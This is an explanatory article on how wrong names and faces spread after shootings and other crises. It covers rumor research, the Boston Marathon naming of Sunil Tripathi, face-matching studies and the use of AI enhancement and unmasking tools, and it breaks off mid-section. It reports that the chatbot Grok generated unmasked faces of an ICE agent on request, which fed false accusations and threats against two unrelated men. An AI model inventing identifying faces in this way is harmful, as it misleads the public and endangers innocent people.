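# Generative AI and the misidentification of people during breaking crisis events

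## Wrong names and wrong faces in the first hours after an attack

Misidentification in a shooting, bombing or similar emergency means linking the wrong name or face to someone involved, such as the perpetrator, a victim or a rescuer. People made such mistakes long before generative AI, which is software that produces new text and images on request. Since 2025, though, many people looking for a culprit online have used it to sharpen blurry footage or draw the face behind a mask, and some have asked a chatbot who did it.

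Witnesses post footage of an attack within minutes, but police may take hours or days to name anybody, and the errors begin in that gap. After a gunman opened fire in a Minneapolis apartment building on the afternoon of September 2, 2026, state investigators did not identify him or the two people he killed until the next day, according to MPR News' *Officials ID suspect, 2 killed in mass shooting at Minneapolis apartment complex* (2026). The gap can last longer. A day after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, the authorities had still not named a suspect. *Fact-checking false claims about shooter's identity in Charlie Kirk shooting* (Abels, Tuquero and Briceño, 2025) reported that social media users and live television commentators spread false information in the meantime.

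On October 15, 2026, a shooter killed three children and a teacher at an elementary school in Bend, Oregon. The police chief told a press conference that officers had identified the suspect as a 16-year-old resident of the city, but did not give a name. That same day, an account on X posted that police had "confirmed the identity" of the shooter, gave a full name and asked readers to spread it. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found that police had not confirmed the name, and the Washington Post published a different one the next day. The chief's statement may have unintentionally helped the false post spread, because people now knew that police had a name.

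### Rumor as a substitute for news

A rumor is a claim that circulates before anyone has verified it, whether it turns out to be true or false. Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues (2018) adopt this definition in their survey, *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media*, and object to papers that use "rumor" to mean a false story. During the 2014 siege of a Sydney café, for example, a radio host with a reputation for spreading rumors claimed that one of the hostages had been in touch with him by phone. Many Twitter users were skeptical, but the claim was true.

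The best-known account of why rumors arise comes from the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, who studied them during and after the Second World War. Their "basic law of rumor" fits on one line:

R ~ i × a

Here R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence. The two factors multiply, so a rumor should die if people stop caring about the subject or if the evidence settles it. An attack on a school raises both i and a. Police can do nothing about i, but they can lower a by publishing facts, and Allport and Postman had some evidence that official statements work this way. Before President Roosevelt addressed the public about the attack on Pearl Harbor, 69% of a group of students believed that the navy's losses were greater than the government admitted. Five days later, after the address, 46%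 of a comparable group believed it. Other news that reached the students in those days may explain some or all of the drop.

Later scholars have treated the law as a rule of thumb. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani wrote in the encyclopedia entry *Rumor* that it identifies the important variables, but that nobody has demonstrated the exact relationship between them. The psychologists Ralph Rosnow and Eric Foster were more critical in an article carried by Arts & Opinion. They wrote that Allport and Postman had adapted the formula from earlier work on how people make predictions, not from research on rumor. Researchers also found "importance" hard to measure, and the law left out emotion. Rosnow's revision puts anxiety alongside uncertainty. Neither version explains why one rumor spreads more than another, so importance and ambiguity can account for why people wanted a name in Bend but not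 for why they chose that particular one.

Shibutani explained rumor by looking at the group. He had spent the war in an internment camp for Japanese Americans in California, where, according to an article from 1619 Education, the community used rumors to cope with "horrible uncertainty". In his account, rumor grows when the demand for news exceeds what official channels supply. People pool the information they have and interpret it based on what they already take for granted, and the version that seems most plausible prevails. In RIT's *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them*, the psychologist Nicholas DiFonzo similarly describes rumor as what happens when people "try to figure out the truth with other people".

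Shibutani cites a study of American soldiers in the South Pacific in which many reports became more accurate as they spread, because the men checked what they heard and stopped listening to comrades who had proved unreliable. But he also concluded from a large set of cases that the quality of such reports depends on how excited people are. When excitement is mild, people talk through established networks and judge what they hear critically. In a catastrophe, new channels form, people become less critical, and rumors come to match the prevailing mood. The hours after an attack plainly fit the second pattern, and strangers on X have few of the long-standing contacts that helped the soldiers weed out bad informants.

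Once people suspect someone, a story can gain detail as it spreads. In laboratory experiments where one person passes a message to the next, the message gets shorter and less accurate. Shibutani contrasts this with a 1951 study of public excitement over the murder of a 15-year-old girl. People suspected a man who had employed her as a baby sitter, and reports built up around that suspicion. They concerned his absence from a party at the time of the crime, his relations with his wife, and things the police were supposedly hiding.

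Researchers in crisis informatics, the study of how people use digital media to make sense of emergencies, now call the process collective sensemaking. *Could This Be True?* (Starbird, Spiro and colleagues, 2016) examined it in tweets about six rumors, three from the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 and three from the Sydney siege. Three coders marked whether each distinct tweet affirmed or denied the rumor and whether it expressed doubt. Some people who expressed doubt shielded themselves with words such as "reportedly" or "unconfirmed". Others engaged in what sociologists call milling, by speculating, asking leading questions, or challenging other people's theories. Milling appeared in 60% of the tweets that expressed uncertainty.

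Such doubt is a healthy sign, but it can disappear quickly. In the Boston case, the share of tweets expressing uncertainty about one falsely accused man fell from 72% to 13% after somebody attributed his name to the police scanner. The post about Bend also cited the police, claiming they had confirmed the name.

Starbird, Prochaska and Yamron argue that much of the raw material in a misleading rumor may be accurate, and that people go wrong mainly when they fit genuine evidence into a slanted frame. Their study of election rumors, summarized on Fabio Giglietto's site, uses data on voting in Arizona. Applying it to shootings is therefore an extrapolation, but the argument fits cases in which a real photograph is given a false caption. Starbird's slides *Returning to Rumoring* list ten conditions that help rumors spread. Two are especially relevant here, that photographs and videos make a claim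 tangible and that rumors travel further when people can add evidence of their own. Before image generators, people had to have or find a picture to add visual evidence, but now they can make one.

### How the errors differ

The most obvious error is a wrong name, as in the false "police have confirmed" post about Bend. A less obvious one is attaching the correct name to the wrong person. After a shooting at a restaurant in Twin Falls, Idaho, in August 2026, internet users published personal details of a US Navy serviceman who shared the suspect's name, and he had to speak out to clear himself, according to Hindustan Times' *US Navy man doxed as Idaho Twin Falls shooting suspect reacts* (2026). Checking the name against police statements would not have revealed the mistake, because the name matched.

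A miscaptioned image is a real photograph of somebody else. The day after the Bend shooting, an X user posted a picture that supposedly showed the attacker, along with abuse of transgender people. Lead Stories ran a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, and found the photograph on the website of a sheriff's office in Virginia. The office had published it in April in connection with an unrelated case.

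Hoaxers may also invent a suspect. On the day of the Minneapolis shooting, an X account styled as a news channel announced that police had identified the gunman's body as that of "31 year old Samantha Hyde", a transgender woman. No official had said so. Lead Stories' *Suspect In Minneapolis Mass Shooting Was NOT Trans Shooter Samantha Hyde* (2026) reported that law enforcement sources had told local newsrooms the suspect was a 35-year-old man. The picture in the post had unnaturally smooth skin, blonde hair that seemed to sit on top of the original head, and distortions around the glasses where a filter had apparently softened the face. Lead Stories attributed these flaws to face filters or ordinary editing software, so the case does not prove that generative AI was involved. Interpreting such visual clues takes judgment, and the reporting on the real suspect is much stronger evidence that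 the post was false.

Since at least 2016, posters have jokingly blamed the comedian Sam Hyde for one mass shooting after another, often with a photograph of him holding a weapon. They adapt his name to the event. After Shinzo Abe, the former Japanese prime minister, was killed in 2022, they called the culprit "Samzuki Hydaiko". Shibutani described people who pass on rumors for entertainment without believing them, and he associated the habit with boredom. The Hyde hoax spreads that kind of rumor during a crisis, when people who have never heard the joke are looking for real news.

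People trying to find the truth can also produce an invented face. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) describes a case in which amateur investigators used an AI tool to remove the mask from a photo of a federal agent. The tool generated a plausible face that led them to the wrong man.

Editing an image can falsify a person's role in an event even when the face and name are right. If a model adds a gun to a bystander's hand, a viewer can correctly recognize the bystander and still mistake them for the perpetrator. This is a borderline case of misidentification, but the result for the bystander is much the same.

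False portraits of victims also circulate. On August 22, 2026, a car going the wrong way on a dual carriageway near Middlesbrough, in the north of England, killed two police officers. Posts paying tribute to them carried a graphic with portraits that supposedly showed the two men. Full Fact's *Fake portraits of police officers killed in crash shared online* (2026) reports that, according to Cleveland Police, the pictures did not show the officers and were made with AI. The graphic also contained an invisible watermark indicating that it was generated with OpenAI's tools. Nothing suggests that the people who shared the tributes meant harm, and the crash was not an attack. But the incident shows that people also want to see the faces of the dead, and that AI can supply portraits of people who never existed.

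### What image generators and chatbots do

An image generator is trained on a large collection of pictures and their descriptions. In the most common design, diffusion, developers add random noise to pictures step by step and train a model to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes it in stages, guided by the user's written request. The result fits the request and resembles the training pictures, but no step checks it against the actual event.

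In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the models available on October 1, 2026, and found that users can also start from a photograph, have one region redrawn without changing the rest, and refine the result over several rounds of conversation. One Google model takes up to fourteen reference images and keeps five people looking consistent from one picture to the next. Agreement between two pictures of a scene is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, because pictures generated from the same references will agree whether or not anything happened. Some models also search the web, so a fabricated scene may contain the right street sign. Wu and colleagues caution that public reporting cannot show how often people misuse the current models, and much of their account of the models' abilities rests on the vendors' own documents.

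A chatbot uses a language model to generate replies word by word, based on what is likely to follow given its training text and the user's input. Many chatbots can also search the web. In the first hours after an attack, neither source helps much, because the training text predates the event and a search may return the rumors the user wants to check. Reuters' *Rumors, misinformation about Charlie Kirk killing rampant on social media* (2025) describes how people who turned to chatbots for clarity after the Kirk shooting were misled.

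### Who acts in these hours

Witnesses supply the first footage and usually know only what happened in front of them. Amateur investigators then work together to identify people, a practice known as crowd sleuthing. They may sincerely want to help, and their work can include patient searches of public records as well as wild guesses.

Influencers and anonymous "breaking news" accounts benefit from attention whether or not their claims are true. After the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, Starbird told KUOW that the natural process of sensemaking was "being manipulated and shaped by attention dynamics", especially in the early moments. Her team found no major disinformation campaign by outside actors behind the rumors. GeekWire reported that online creators were already using AI to make images and memes about the shooting.

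Professional journalists are deliberately slower. The News Literacy Project, an American educational group, advises readers to treat a notice that a story is still developing as a sign that reporters are verifying information, though some people see it as evidence of a cover-up. Police have the most reliable information but often also the strongest reasons to withhold it, and even a professional may not know who is responsible for releasing it. When Lead Stories asked the Minneapolis police for the gunman's name, the police referred the site to a state bureau, which did not immediately reply.

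Platform staff decide how widely software recommends a post and whether to label it, and AI companies decide which requests their tools will refuse. They make most of these choices before an attack, whereas everyone else has to improvise once it happens.

### The person on the receiving end

Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old from Toronto whom internet users wrongly named as Kirk's killer, told CBC that he woke from a nap to a panicked phone call from his daughter, who told him to delete his social media accounts. He said he had never heard of Kirk before the shooting, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. In the Idaho case, people online accused another man besides the Navy serviceman, and police referred to threats and harassment in their statement about him, according to Hindustan Times' *Man falsely accused of being Twin Falls In-N-Out shooter* (2026).

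The fullest account of such a misidentification comes from a criminal case rather than a breaking attack. In *He shares a name with a Cornell rape suspect*, Wallack, Nover and Waldvogel (2026) describe an engineering student at the University of Pennsylvania who shares a first and last name with a man accused of taking part in a gang rape at Cornell University. Strangers found the student's cellphone number and sent abusive texts, his face appeared in angry videos, and his friends and family received threats. He had never attended Cornell, and he now says so in his LinkedIn biography, with the "not" in capitals.

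## How online crowds settle on the wrong person

The strangers who harassed the Penn student started with the name of a real suspect. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, people online started with photographs of a crowd and named a student who had nothing to do with the attack. Researchers were collecting tweets that week, so the record of how a resemblance became a public accusation is unusually detailed.

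On April 15, 2013, two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 260. After the FBI released pictures of the torn backpacks, users of the discussion forums Reddit and 4chan searched photographs of the scene for anyone with a similar bag, a weak clue at an event where many people carry one. GBH's *Social Media's Rush to Judgment in the Boston Bombings* (2013) recounts that the New York Post then pictured two teenagers on its front page under the headline "Bag Men". Forum users had studied photographs of the two, but neither had any part in the attack.

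### Three rumors in 10.6 million tweets

Starbird, Maddock and colleagues, in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (2014), used the Boston Marathon bombing to test whether crowds on Twitter correct false rumors. An earlier study of Twitter after the 2010 earthquake in Chile had suggested that they might, finding roughly one tweet denying a false rumor for every tweet spreading it. Starbird's team collected about 10.6 million tweets from 4.7 million accounts, all containing "boston", "bomb", "explosion", "marathon" or "blast". They picked three rumors that later proved false and coded each distinct tweet about them as misinformation, correction or other.

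| Rumor | Tweets found | Misinformation | Corrections | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An eight-year-old girl died while running the marathon | 93,353 | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44:1 |
| Navy SEALs or private security agents planted the bombs | 4,525 | 3,793 | 212 | 18:1 |
| Sunil Tripathi was one of the bombers | 29,416 | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5:1 |

The first rumor grew out of a true NBC News report that an eight-year-old spectator had died. The child was a boy, but about 45 minutes later a Twitter user described him as a girl who had been running. Four minutes after that, somebody else attached a photograph of a girl in a race.

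The second rumor began when forum users searching for backpacks noticed two men in matching clothes with dark bags. They took an emblem on one man's hat as a sign that he was a Navy SEAL. Later versions made the men employees of a private security company. The rumor returned even after the police had caught the surviving bomber. Most people who posted corrections criticized the speculation from outside instead of talking to those who believed it.

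These ratios are based on tweet counts and don't measure how many people read or believed the rumors. The collection also began more than two and a half hours after the explosions, was capped at 50 tweets a second, and broke down several times. *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures* (2015), by Maddock, Starbird and colleagues, sorted the same tweets into finer categories and counted only 87 corrections of the Navy SEAL rumor instead of 212, so the 18:1 figure is uncertain. In both papers, though, the Tripathi rumor, which did the most damage to a family, drew a much larger share of corrections than the other two.

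### The naming of Sunil Tripathi

Sunil Tripathi was a 22-year-old student at Brown University who had been missing since March 16. His relatives had publicized their search, so his name and face were already online when the FBI released grainy pictures of two suspects shortly after 5pm on April 18.

At 7:39pm a former high school classmate tweeted that Tripathi resembled the man the FBI called Suspect 2. One of the earliest tweets to make the comparison included the caveat that the photos were "too grainy to say for sure". By 7:47pm another user had called him one of the bombers, with no such caveat. A Reddit thread took up the claim, but it spread slowly on Twitter, where one to three tweets a minute linked Tripathi to the bombing between 8pm and 2am. Maddock and colleagues coded 520 of the first 725 tweets as speculation.

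During those hours two men shot a police officer near MIT, stole a car and fought the police in the suburb of Watertown. Many Reddit users were listening to police radio and typing out what they heard. On one channel an officer spelled a name, "M as in Mike, Mulugeta", in a matter unrelated to the bombing. According to CJR's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015), this became a suspect called "Mike Mulugeta".

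At 2:43am on April 19 a Twitter user announced that the Boston police had identified two suspects, Mike Mulugeta and Sunil Tripathi. Seven minutes later another user attributed the names to the police scanner. (The 2014 paper prints both times as "pm", but the later paper gives 2:50am.) Before 3am, tweets spreading the accusation rose from 40 to 4,690 per ten minutes.

Nobody has found Tripathi's name in the radio recordings. The journalist Alexis Madrigal reconstructed the night for The Atlantic. According to the computer scientist Kurt Luther's summary in *#BostonBombing*, many amateur sleuths still told Madrigal they had heard the name. Madrigal acknowledged that the recordings might be incomplete. A CBS cameraman and a BuzzFeed reporter were among those who quickly retweeted the false report, and other news outlets then picked it up.

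Between 3am and 4am Tripathi's sister missed 58 calls. One reporter left a message stating as fact that her brother had been identified on the scanner as a potential suspect. The family took down the Facebook page they had made for the search because of the abuse they were receiving, and at least one Twitter user then treated its disappearance as suspicious, calling it "weird".

A second wave of tweets before 5am came largely from a post that claimed to show Tripathi in the same photograph as the boy who died. Philadelphia Magazine's *Times Examines How Reddit Smeared Missing Philly Student as Boston Bomber* reports that speculation continued after the NBC correspondent Pete Williams said at 5:16am that Tripathi was not a suspect. Corrections overtook misinformation at 6:48am, and shortly before 7am the FBI and news outlets named the real suspects, the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev.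 The false accusation largely died out within a few hours. Naming the suspects did much to end it, but its volume had been falling since a peak at about 3am, and gaps in the data make the final stage hard to reconstruct.

Tripathi had died on the day he went missing, a month before the bombing. Some people still believed the scanner report after they knew he was innocent. A New Statesman piece (2013) corrected the name but said that the Boston police had been "mistaken", which wrongly implied that an officer had named him.

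### Apparent proof mattered more than resemblance

For seven hours, the claim that Tripathi looked a little like Suspect 2 was public on Twitter, but few people shared it. Sharing surged when users believed that the police had named him. Most of the early tweets were guesses, but across the whole rumor Maddock and colleagues counted 2,620 tweets that speculated and 19,024 that stated the accusation as fact.

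The manhunt was at its height then, so a larger audience probably explains part of the surge. But the other rumors also suggest that images increased sharing. Maddock and colleagues found that the first tweet about a girl killed while running got two retweets, while a version with a photograph, posted four minutes later, got 555. They also traced a fourth rumor, about a man who had planned to propose to his girlfriend after the race and found her dead. It got a second burst of sharing when users attached a Boston Globe photograph of a man comforting an injured woman. The photograph was miscaptioned, and somebody pointed that out hours before tweets containing it peaked.

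A real photograph with a false caption and an imaginary police announcement both let readers think that someone has already checked the claim. When a claim rests only on resemblance, people can look for themselves, and some of them will disagree. At 2:40am, just before the surge, one user was still telling others that Tripathi looked nothing like the suspects.

### Why people pick the wrong face

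Most of us recognize friends instantly, even in bad pictures, and this makes us overconfident about recognizing strangers. *Super‐recognisers in Action* (Bobak, Hancock and Bate, 2015) cites an earlier experiment in which people easily recognized familiar faces in poor security footage but did little better than chance with unfamiliar ones. Tripathi's classmate knew what he looked like, but almost everyone who compared the pictures afterwards did not.

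People make mistakes when matching faces even if the photographs are clear. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) showed 113 people 80 pairs of faces and asked whether each pair was the same person. They were right about 81% of the time. When the pair showed two different people, participants wrongly answered "same" in 21% of cases in the first round and 31% by the third. People who spend a night going through hundreds of pictures may also become more likely to accept a false match.

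The time between two photographs also affects how accurately people match faces. *Individual differences in emotion regulation and face recognition* (Megreya et al., 2013) reports that people correctly matched 90% of pairs taken on the same day but 70% of pairs taken months apart. Anyone comparing an FBI image with pictures of a missing man had to rely on older photographs.

Matching faces is even harder with security footage. For *Masked and elusive*, Sagana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filmed mock thefts from a high corner and reduced the quality to four frames a second. They asked 229 people, who could replay each video as often as they liked, whether the thief was the person in a photo below it. Participants were right 74% of the time when both faces were fully visible, but only 57% to 59% when the thief wore a hat and scarf, compared with 50% for guessing. In most conditions, their confidence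 was a poor guide to their accuracy. The difficulty of identifying masked faces helps explain why people are tempted to have an AI tool draw the missing part, although the tool cannot recover what the camera did not record.

Experience does not necessarily make people better at matching faces. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had Australian passport officers compare live visitors with photos on a screen. The officers accepted 14% of photos that showed somebody else, even though the lookalikes came from a small and varied group of students. In a second test, with pairs of photographs, the officers were about as inaccurate as students. Officers with long careers did no better than recent recruits, possibly because they seldom learn whether a decision was right. Amateur sleuths learn this only in the rare cases where officials name the person.

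### When the culprit is not among the candidates

In all these tests, people compare a single pair of faces, but a crowd searches through many without knowing whether the right one is there. Bobak and colleagues gave 20 ordinary viewers a still from a video and ten photographs that might include the same man. When he was absent, the viewers still picked somebody about 35% of the time.

Searching more faces produces more false matches. Suppose that forum users compare a suspect's picture with 1,000 faces and wrongly accept only 1% of strangers, a far lower error rate than the passport officers'. They will accept about ten innocent people. If the culprit is among the 1,000, he is at best one of about eleven matches. If he is not, all the matches are wrong, and the users cannot tell this from the faces alone.

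Online crowds also tend to settle on people whose names and pictures are easy to find. Tripathi's were easy to find because his family was looking for him.

Another drawback of a large pool is that it contains better lookalikes. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used software to search more than a million passport photographs and showed people the eight closest faces. Students were wrong on over half of these lists, even though half of them contained the right person. The researchers attribute part of the difficulty to the software, which found strangers who were easier to mistake for the target than those a human could have picked from a small collection. Thousands of forum users looking for a resemblance do something similar by hand.

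### Agreement without independent evidence

Trusting a crowd can seem reasonable because combining many opinions can work well. Carragher and Hancock averaged the answers of three people who had judged the same faces separately, and accuracy rose from about 81% to 88.5%. Averaging three answers from the same person reached only 84%. Three people do better because they make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out.

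People on Twitter did not reach their judgments independently. Maddock and colleagues found that 77% of the tweets about Tripathi were retweets. Retweeting the scanner report added no evidence for it. Even the sleuths who were sure they had heard his name on the radio may only have read it while they were listening.

According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015), people who learn others' estimates usually move toward the most common ones, so a group can appear to agree on an answer that is far from the truth. This does not always happen, and *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022), a reanalysis of four experiments with 2,885 people, found that the effect depends on how the network is arranged and what people guessed at the start. But experiments of this kind ask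 for quantities, where a group's errors can average out. Errors can't average out when a crowd is trying to name a person, and even a nearly correct accusation falls on someone innocent.

A crowd could also gain from discussion if its members combined different pieces of evidence. Krafft, Zhou and colleagues looked for this in the rumor about the running girl in *Centralized, Parallel, and Distributed Information Processing during Collective Sensemaking* (2017). They sorted 4,826 distinct tweets into 27 versions of the story, using details such as whether the child was a boy or was running for charity, and worked out which versions could have come from which. Versions that drew on at most one earlier version accounted for 96% to 97% of all the tweets, including retweets, so people mostly repeated or embellished a single story. Denials appeared almost immediately, but the main versions continued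 to circulate.

The method assumes that each detail was invented only once, which is unlikely to be strictly true, and it covers only one rumor. The Tripathi rumor probably involved more conversation. Samples of 100 tweets about him contained an average of 555 different words, compared with 362 for the running girl. The Tripathi rumor was also the only one of Maddock and colleagues' four in which corrections eventually outnumbered misinformation. More discussion may have helped people abandon the error in the morning, but it did not prevent the surge at 3am.

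### Nobody was responsible for checking

Many people joined the search out of a sense of duty. Poynter (2013) reported that one Reddit user told other members that searching gave them "some semblance of control" over the tragedy. But no editor had to approve names on the forum, and a user who named the wrong person could delete the post.

News organizations do have people who check reports, but their checks failed that night too. Journalists from AP, CNN, Bloomberg and Reuters contacted the Tripathi family, CJR reported. Calling relatives is a normal way to verify a story, but Tripathi's relatives could not have known whether the police suspected him, and the calls themselves did harm. Neal Broffman, who made a documentary about Tripathi, told CJR that reporters should not have made the calls based on hearsay. The police could have confirmed or denied the report, which is why NBC's eventual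 denial was useful.

Everyone who passed on the names could believe that somebody else had checked them. Twitter users relied on the police scanner, which they assumed others had heard, and some reporters relied on the tweets. When reporters retweeted the names, the accusation looked like news. Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, later apologized for the site's part in what he called "online witch hunts".

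### What organized investigators do differently

The same Reddit users were helpful when they were not naming people. Marcus DiPaola, a freelance photojournalist, told CJR that their transcripts of police radio worked like a newsroom's assignment desk. The transcripts led him to an FBI search and to a place where hundreds of National Guard soldiers were assembling. He could check the information by going there, and a mistake would have meant a wasted trip. DiPaola also posted basic rules for the forum, including that it was unethical to share the names of suspects, victims or people who had merely been in the area.

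The volunteers who identified participants in the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol followed a similar rule. The main groups asked members to send names to the FBI instead of posting them. Volunteers gave unidentified people nicknames, tracked them from one video to another by their clothes, and looked for the same clothes in pictures the suspects had posted. Agents could then check a name against phone records, driver's license photos and interviews with people who knew the suspect.

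These volunteers also had an easier problem. The Boston photographs showed men with backpacks, so the sleuths had to guess who had committed the crime and then guess his name. Cameras at the Capitol had recorded people breaking in or attacking officers, many with their faces uncovered, so the volunteers only had to find names, and they had months or years to do it.

Without the rules, people misidentified suspects even from good footage. In the days after the attack, social media users publicly accused a retired Chicago firefighter of throwing a fire extinguisher at police officers, although he was in Chicago at the time. Arrests show which of the volunteers' names held up but not how many wrong names the FBI discarded, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

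Experiments suggest which safeguards matter most. One is to have several people compare the faces without seeing each other's answers, as in Carragher and Hancock's study. Another is to choose people who are good at recognising faces. Bobak and colleagues tested seven "super-recognisers", who have an exceptional memory for faces. When the culprit was not in the line-up, the super-recognisers picked a wrong man about 8% of the time, compared with 35% for ordinary viewers.

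Specialist training may also help. White and colleagues' test with lists of eight faces included seven passport office specialists who examine suspected fraud. They were right on 69% of the lists, compared with about 48% for ordinary passport staff and untrained participants. The specialists missed the right person about as often as everybody else but were much less likely to choose a wrong one, the error that matters most to a bystander. The group was small, and the researchers could not tell whether training or natural ability explained the difference. Even these specialists were wrong on almost a third of the lists, so investigators still need evidence other than the face before they accuse anyone.

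## What an AI tool does when asked to sharpen or unmask a face

The specialists who examined those lists of eight faces were looking at real photographs. If someone runs a suspect's picture through a generative model before comparing it, part of the face is invented, and the less the camera recorded, the larger that part is. AI enhancement sharpens or enlarges an unclear image, and engineers call it super-resolution when the aim is to add pixels. AI unmasking draws whatever a mask or other object covers, using a general technique for filling in missing areas called inpainting.

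### Many faces fit the same picture

Suppose a man's face fills a square of 16 by 16 pixels in a bystander's video, and an AI tool enlarges it to 128 by 128. Leaving color aside, the camera recorded 256 brightness values, and the new picture has 16,384. Each original pixel is roughly the average of the 64 new pixels that replace it, and many combinations of 64 values have the same average. For example, an even patch of skin can produce the same pixel as a slightly lighter patch with a small mole.

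In symbols, let x be the detailed face, D the operation that shrinks it, and y the small picture that results:

y = Dx

Now take any pattern z that averages to zero within every block of 64 pixels, so that Dz = 0. Then:

D(x + z) = Dx + Dz = y

The altered face, x + z, would have produced the same blurry picture as the real one, so no one can tell from y which face is real. Engineers call such a problem ill-posed. A mask makes the problem worse because D deletes the covered pixels, so z can be any change to the covered area, including a different mouth or jaw.

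The tool still has to return one picture, and its training data decide which. The principle is Bayes' rule:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) × p(x)

The left side is the probability of a particular face given the picture. On the right, p(y | x) measures how well the face fits the picture, and p(x) measures how common such a face is among the photographs the model learned from. Image generators only approximate this calculation, but it explains their behavior. A blurry image still rules out many faces. Under a mask, every jaw fits equally well, so the result depends on which jaws usually go with eyes and a forehead like the visible ones. Those features carry some information about age, sex and build, so a generated face may resemble the wearer more than a random stranger would, but still be wrong about the details that distinguish the wearer from thousands of similar people.

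Diffusion models start from random noise, so a second request will usually produce a different face. In *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models*, dos Santos, Laroca and colleagues (2026) deal with this by generating two versions of each face and averaging them. Averaging every face that fits the original image would be safest, but the result would look blurry, which isn't what people want when they ask for a sharper picture.

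Most tools therefore aim for realism, but *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) shows mathematically that the better a restored image looks, the more uncertainty it carries, which in practice means more invented detail. *IQPFR* (2025), which presents a face restoration model, acknowledges that no method preserves a person's identity perfectly and that anyone trying to recognize somebody from a restored picture may be misled. *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* (2026) finds that how good a face looks in security footage often doesn't match how useful it is to recognition software.

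Some of the details these tools invent are easy to see. On January 24, 2026, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed a nurse, Alex Pretti, and thousands of people shared an AI-sharpened still from a bystander's video. One of the agents in it has no head, as Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti's killing is the latest altered photo* (2026) pointed out. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) found that the tool had also turned the sole of a man's boot into something like a jagged rock. Other users tried to match the gun in the video to an official photograph of the weapon agents had confiscated. CP24's *Here's how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* (2026) reported that the tools produced a detailed gun that did not match the one in the photograph.

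The errors that matter most for identification are also the hardest to notice. A viewer who would spot a missing head can't tell that the nose is wrong on a man they have never seen.

AI enhancement can also make people reject a correct identification. After the killing of Charlie Kirk, Cooper and Farid write, social media users doubted that the police had the right man because his mugshot did not look like a widely shared, AI-enhanced version of a grainy surveillance photo. The model had made up almost all of the facial features in the enhanced version.

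### The unmasked agent and the name Steve Grove

On January 7, 2026, a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old woman, in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed the shooting, but the agent kept his face covered, and federal officials did not name him.

Within hours, people on X were uploading frames from the videos and asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to remove the agent's mask, which it did. AFP's *After Minneapolis shooting, AI fabrications of victim and shooter* (2026) reports dozens of posts with such pictures. In one, which drew more than 1.3 million views, the head of a political action committee demanded the agent's name. He later said he had deleted the post after learning the image was AI-generated, but AFP found it still visible.

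The AI images differed from one another. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) describes one in which the man points with one hand and holds a phone in the other, another in which he smiles, and a third in which he has both hands on the phone. News organizations soon identified the agent as Jonathan Ross, using court records about an earlier incident in which a driver had dragged him. The Star Tribune reported that his face did not match the AI image.

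By late on the day of the shooting, the name Steve Grove was circulating with the picture. By the next morning, strangers were attacking at least two men with that name online, though neither had anything to do with the shooting. One, Steven Grove, owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and woke to find his Facebook page full of accusations. "I never go by 'Steve,'" he told the Springfield Daily Citizen, in remarks carried by NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), adding that he doesn't work for ICE and has 20 inches of hair. He received threats against himself and his family. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly turned down his appeal.

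The other Steve Grove is the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. *False Identification of ICE Shooter as "Steve Grove" Targets Unrelated Individuals* (Hillis, 2026) quotes a user who proposed finding his address and wrote, "We will be his nightmare!" Some users accused the newspaper of covering up for him, and kept doing so after credible outlets had named the real agent. An X user with more than 155,000 followers wrote that Grove and his paper shared responsibility for the shooting.

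Nobody has established where the name came from. The researcher Renée DiResta told the publisher that users had probably put the AI-generated face into a reverse image search, which brought up the name. This is plausible because a newly generated face has no earlier copies online, so a search can only return pictures that look similar. Tuquero noted that the gun shop owner does resemble the man in the AI images, but the resemblance alone doesn't establish the order of events. NPR wrote that the origin of the name was "not immediately clear", and Associated Press' *Minneapolis shooting prompts spread of misrepresented and fabricated images online* (2026) reached the same conclusion.

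Later accounts were more definite. CP24 said NPR had reported that the altered image contributed to the false identification, but NPR did not go that far. Cooper and Farid, citing the NPR article, state as fact that the image search led to the name. Without a post or search record from that evening, DiResta's explanation remains the best available guess.

The Associated Press also checked a rumor that was easier to settle. Users had shared a picture of a man with a Nazi tattoo behind his right ear and said he was the agent. The real footage shows that the agent has no tattoo behind his right ear and that the lobe has a different shape. The unmasked part of the agent's face was enough to rule this man out, though not enough to identify the agent.

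### Testing the tools on faces with known answers

The Grove case shows that a generated face can be wrong, but not how often. In March 2026, Cooper and Farid set out to measure this by giving commercial tools images of people with covered faces whose identities they already knew.

Cooper and Farid scored resemblance with ArcFace, a face recognition system that converts each face into a list of 512 numbers. The similarity of two faces is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. To learn what typical scores look like, they compared two photographs of each of 100 people, 9,800 pairs of strangers of the same gender and race, and 63 pairs of celebrity lookalikes from an article in *People* magazine.

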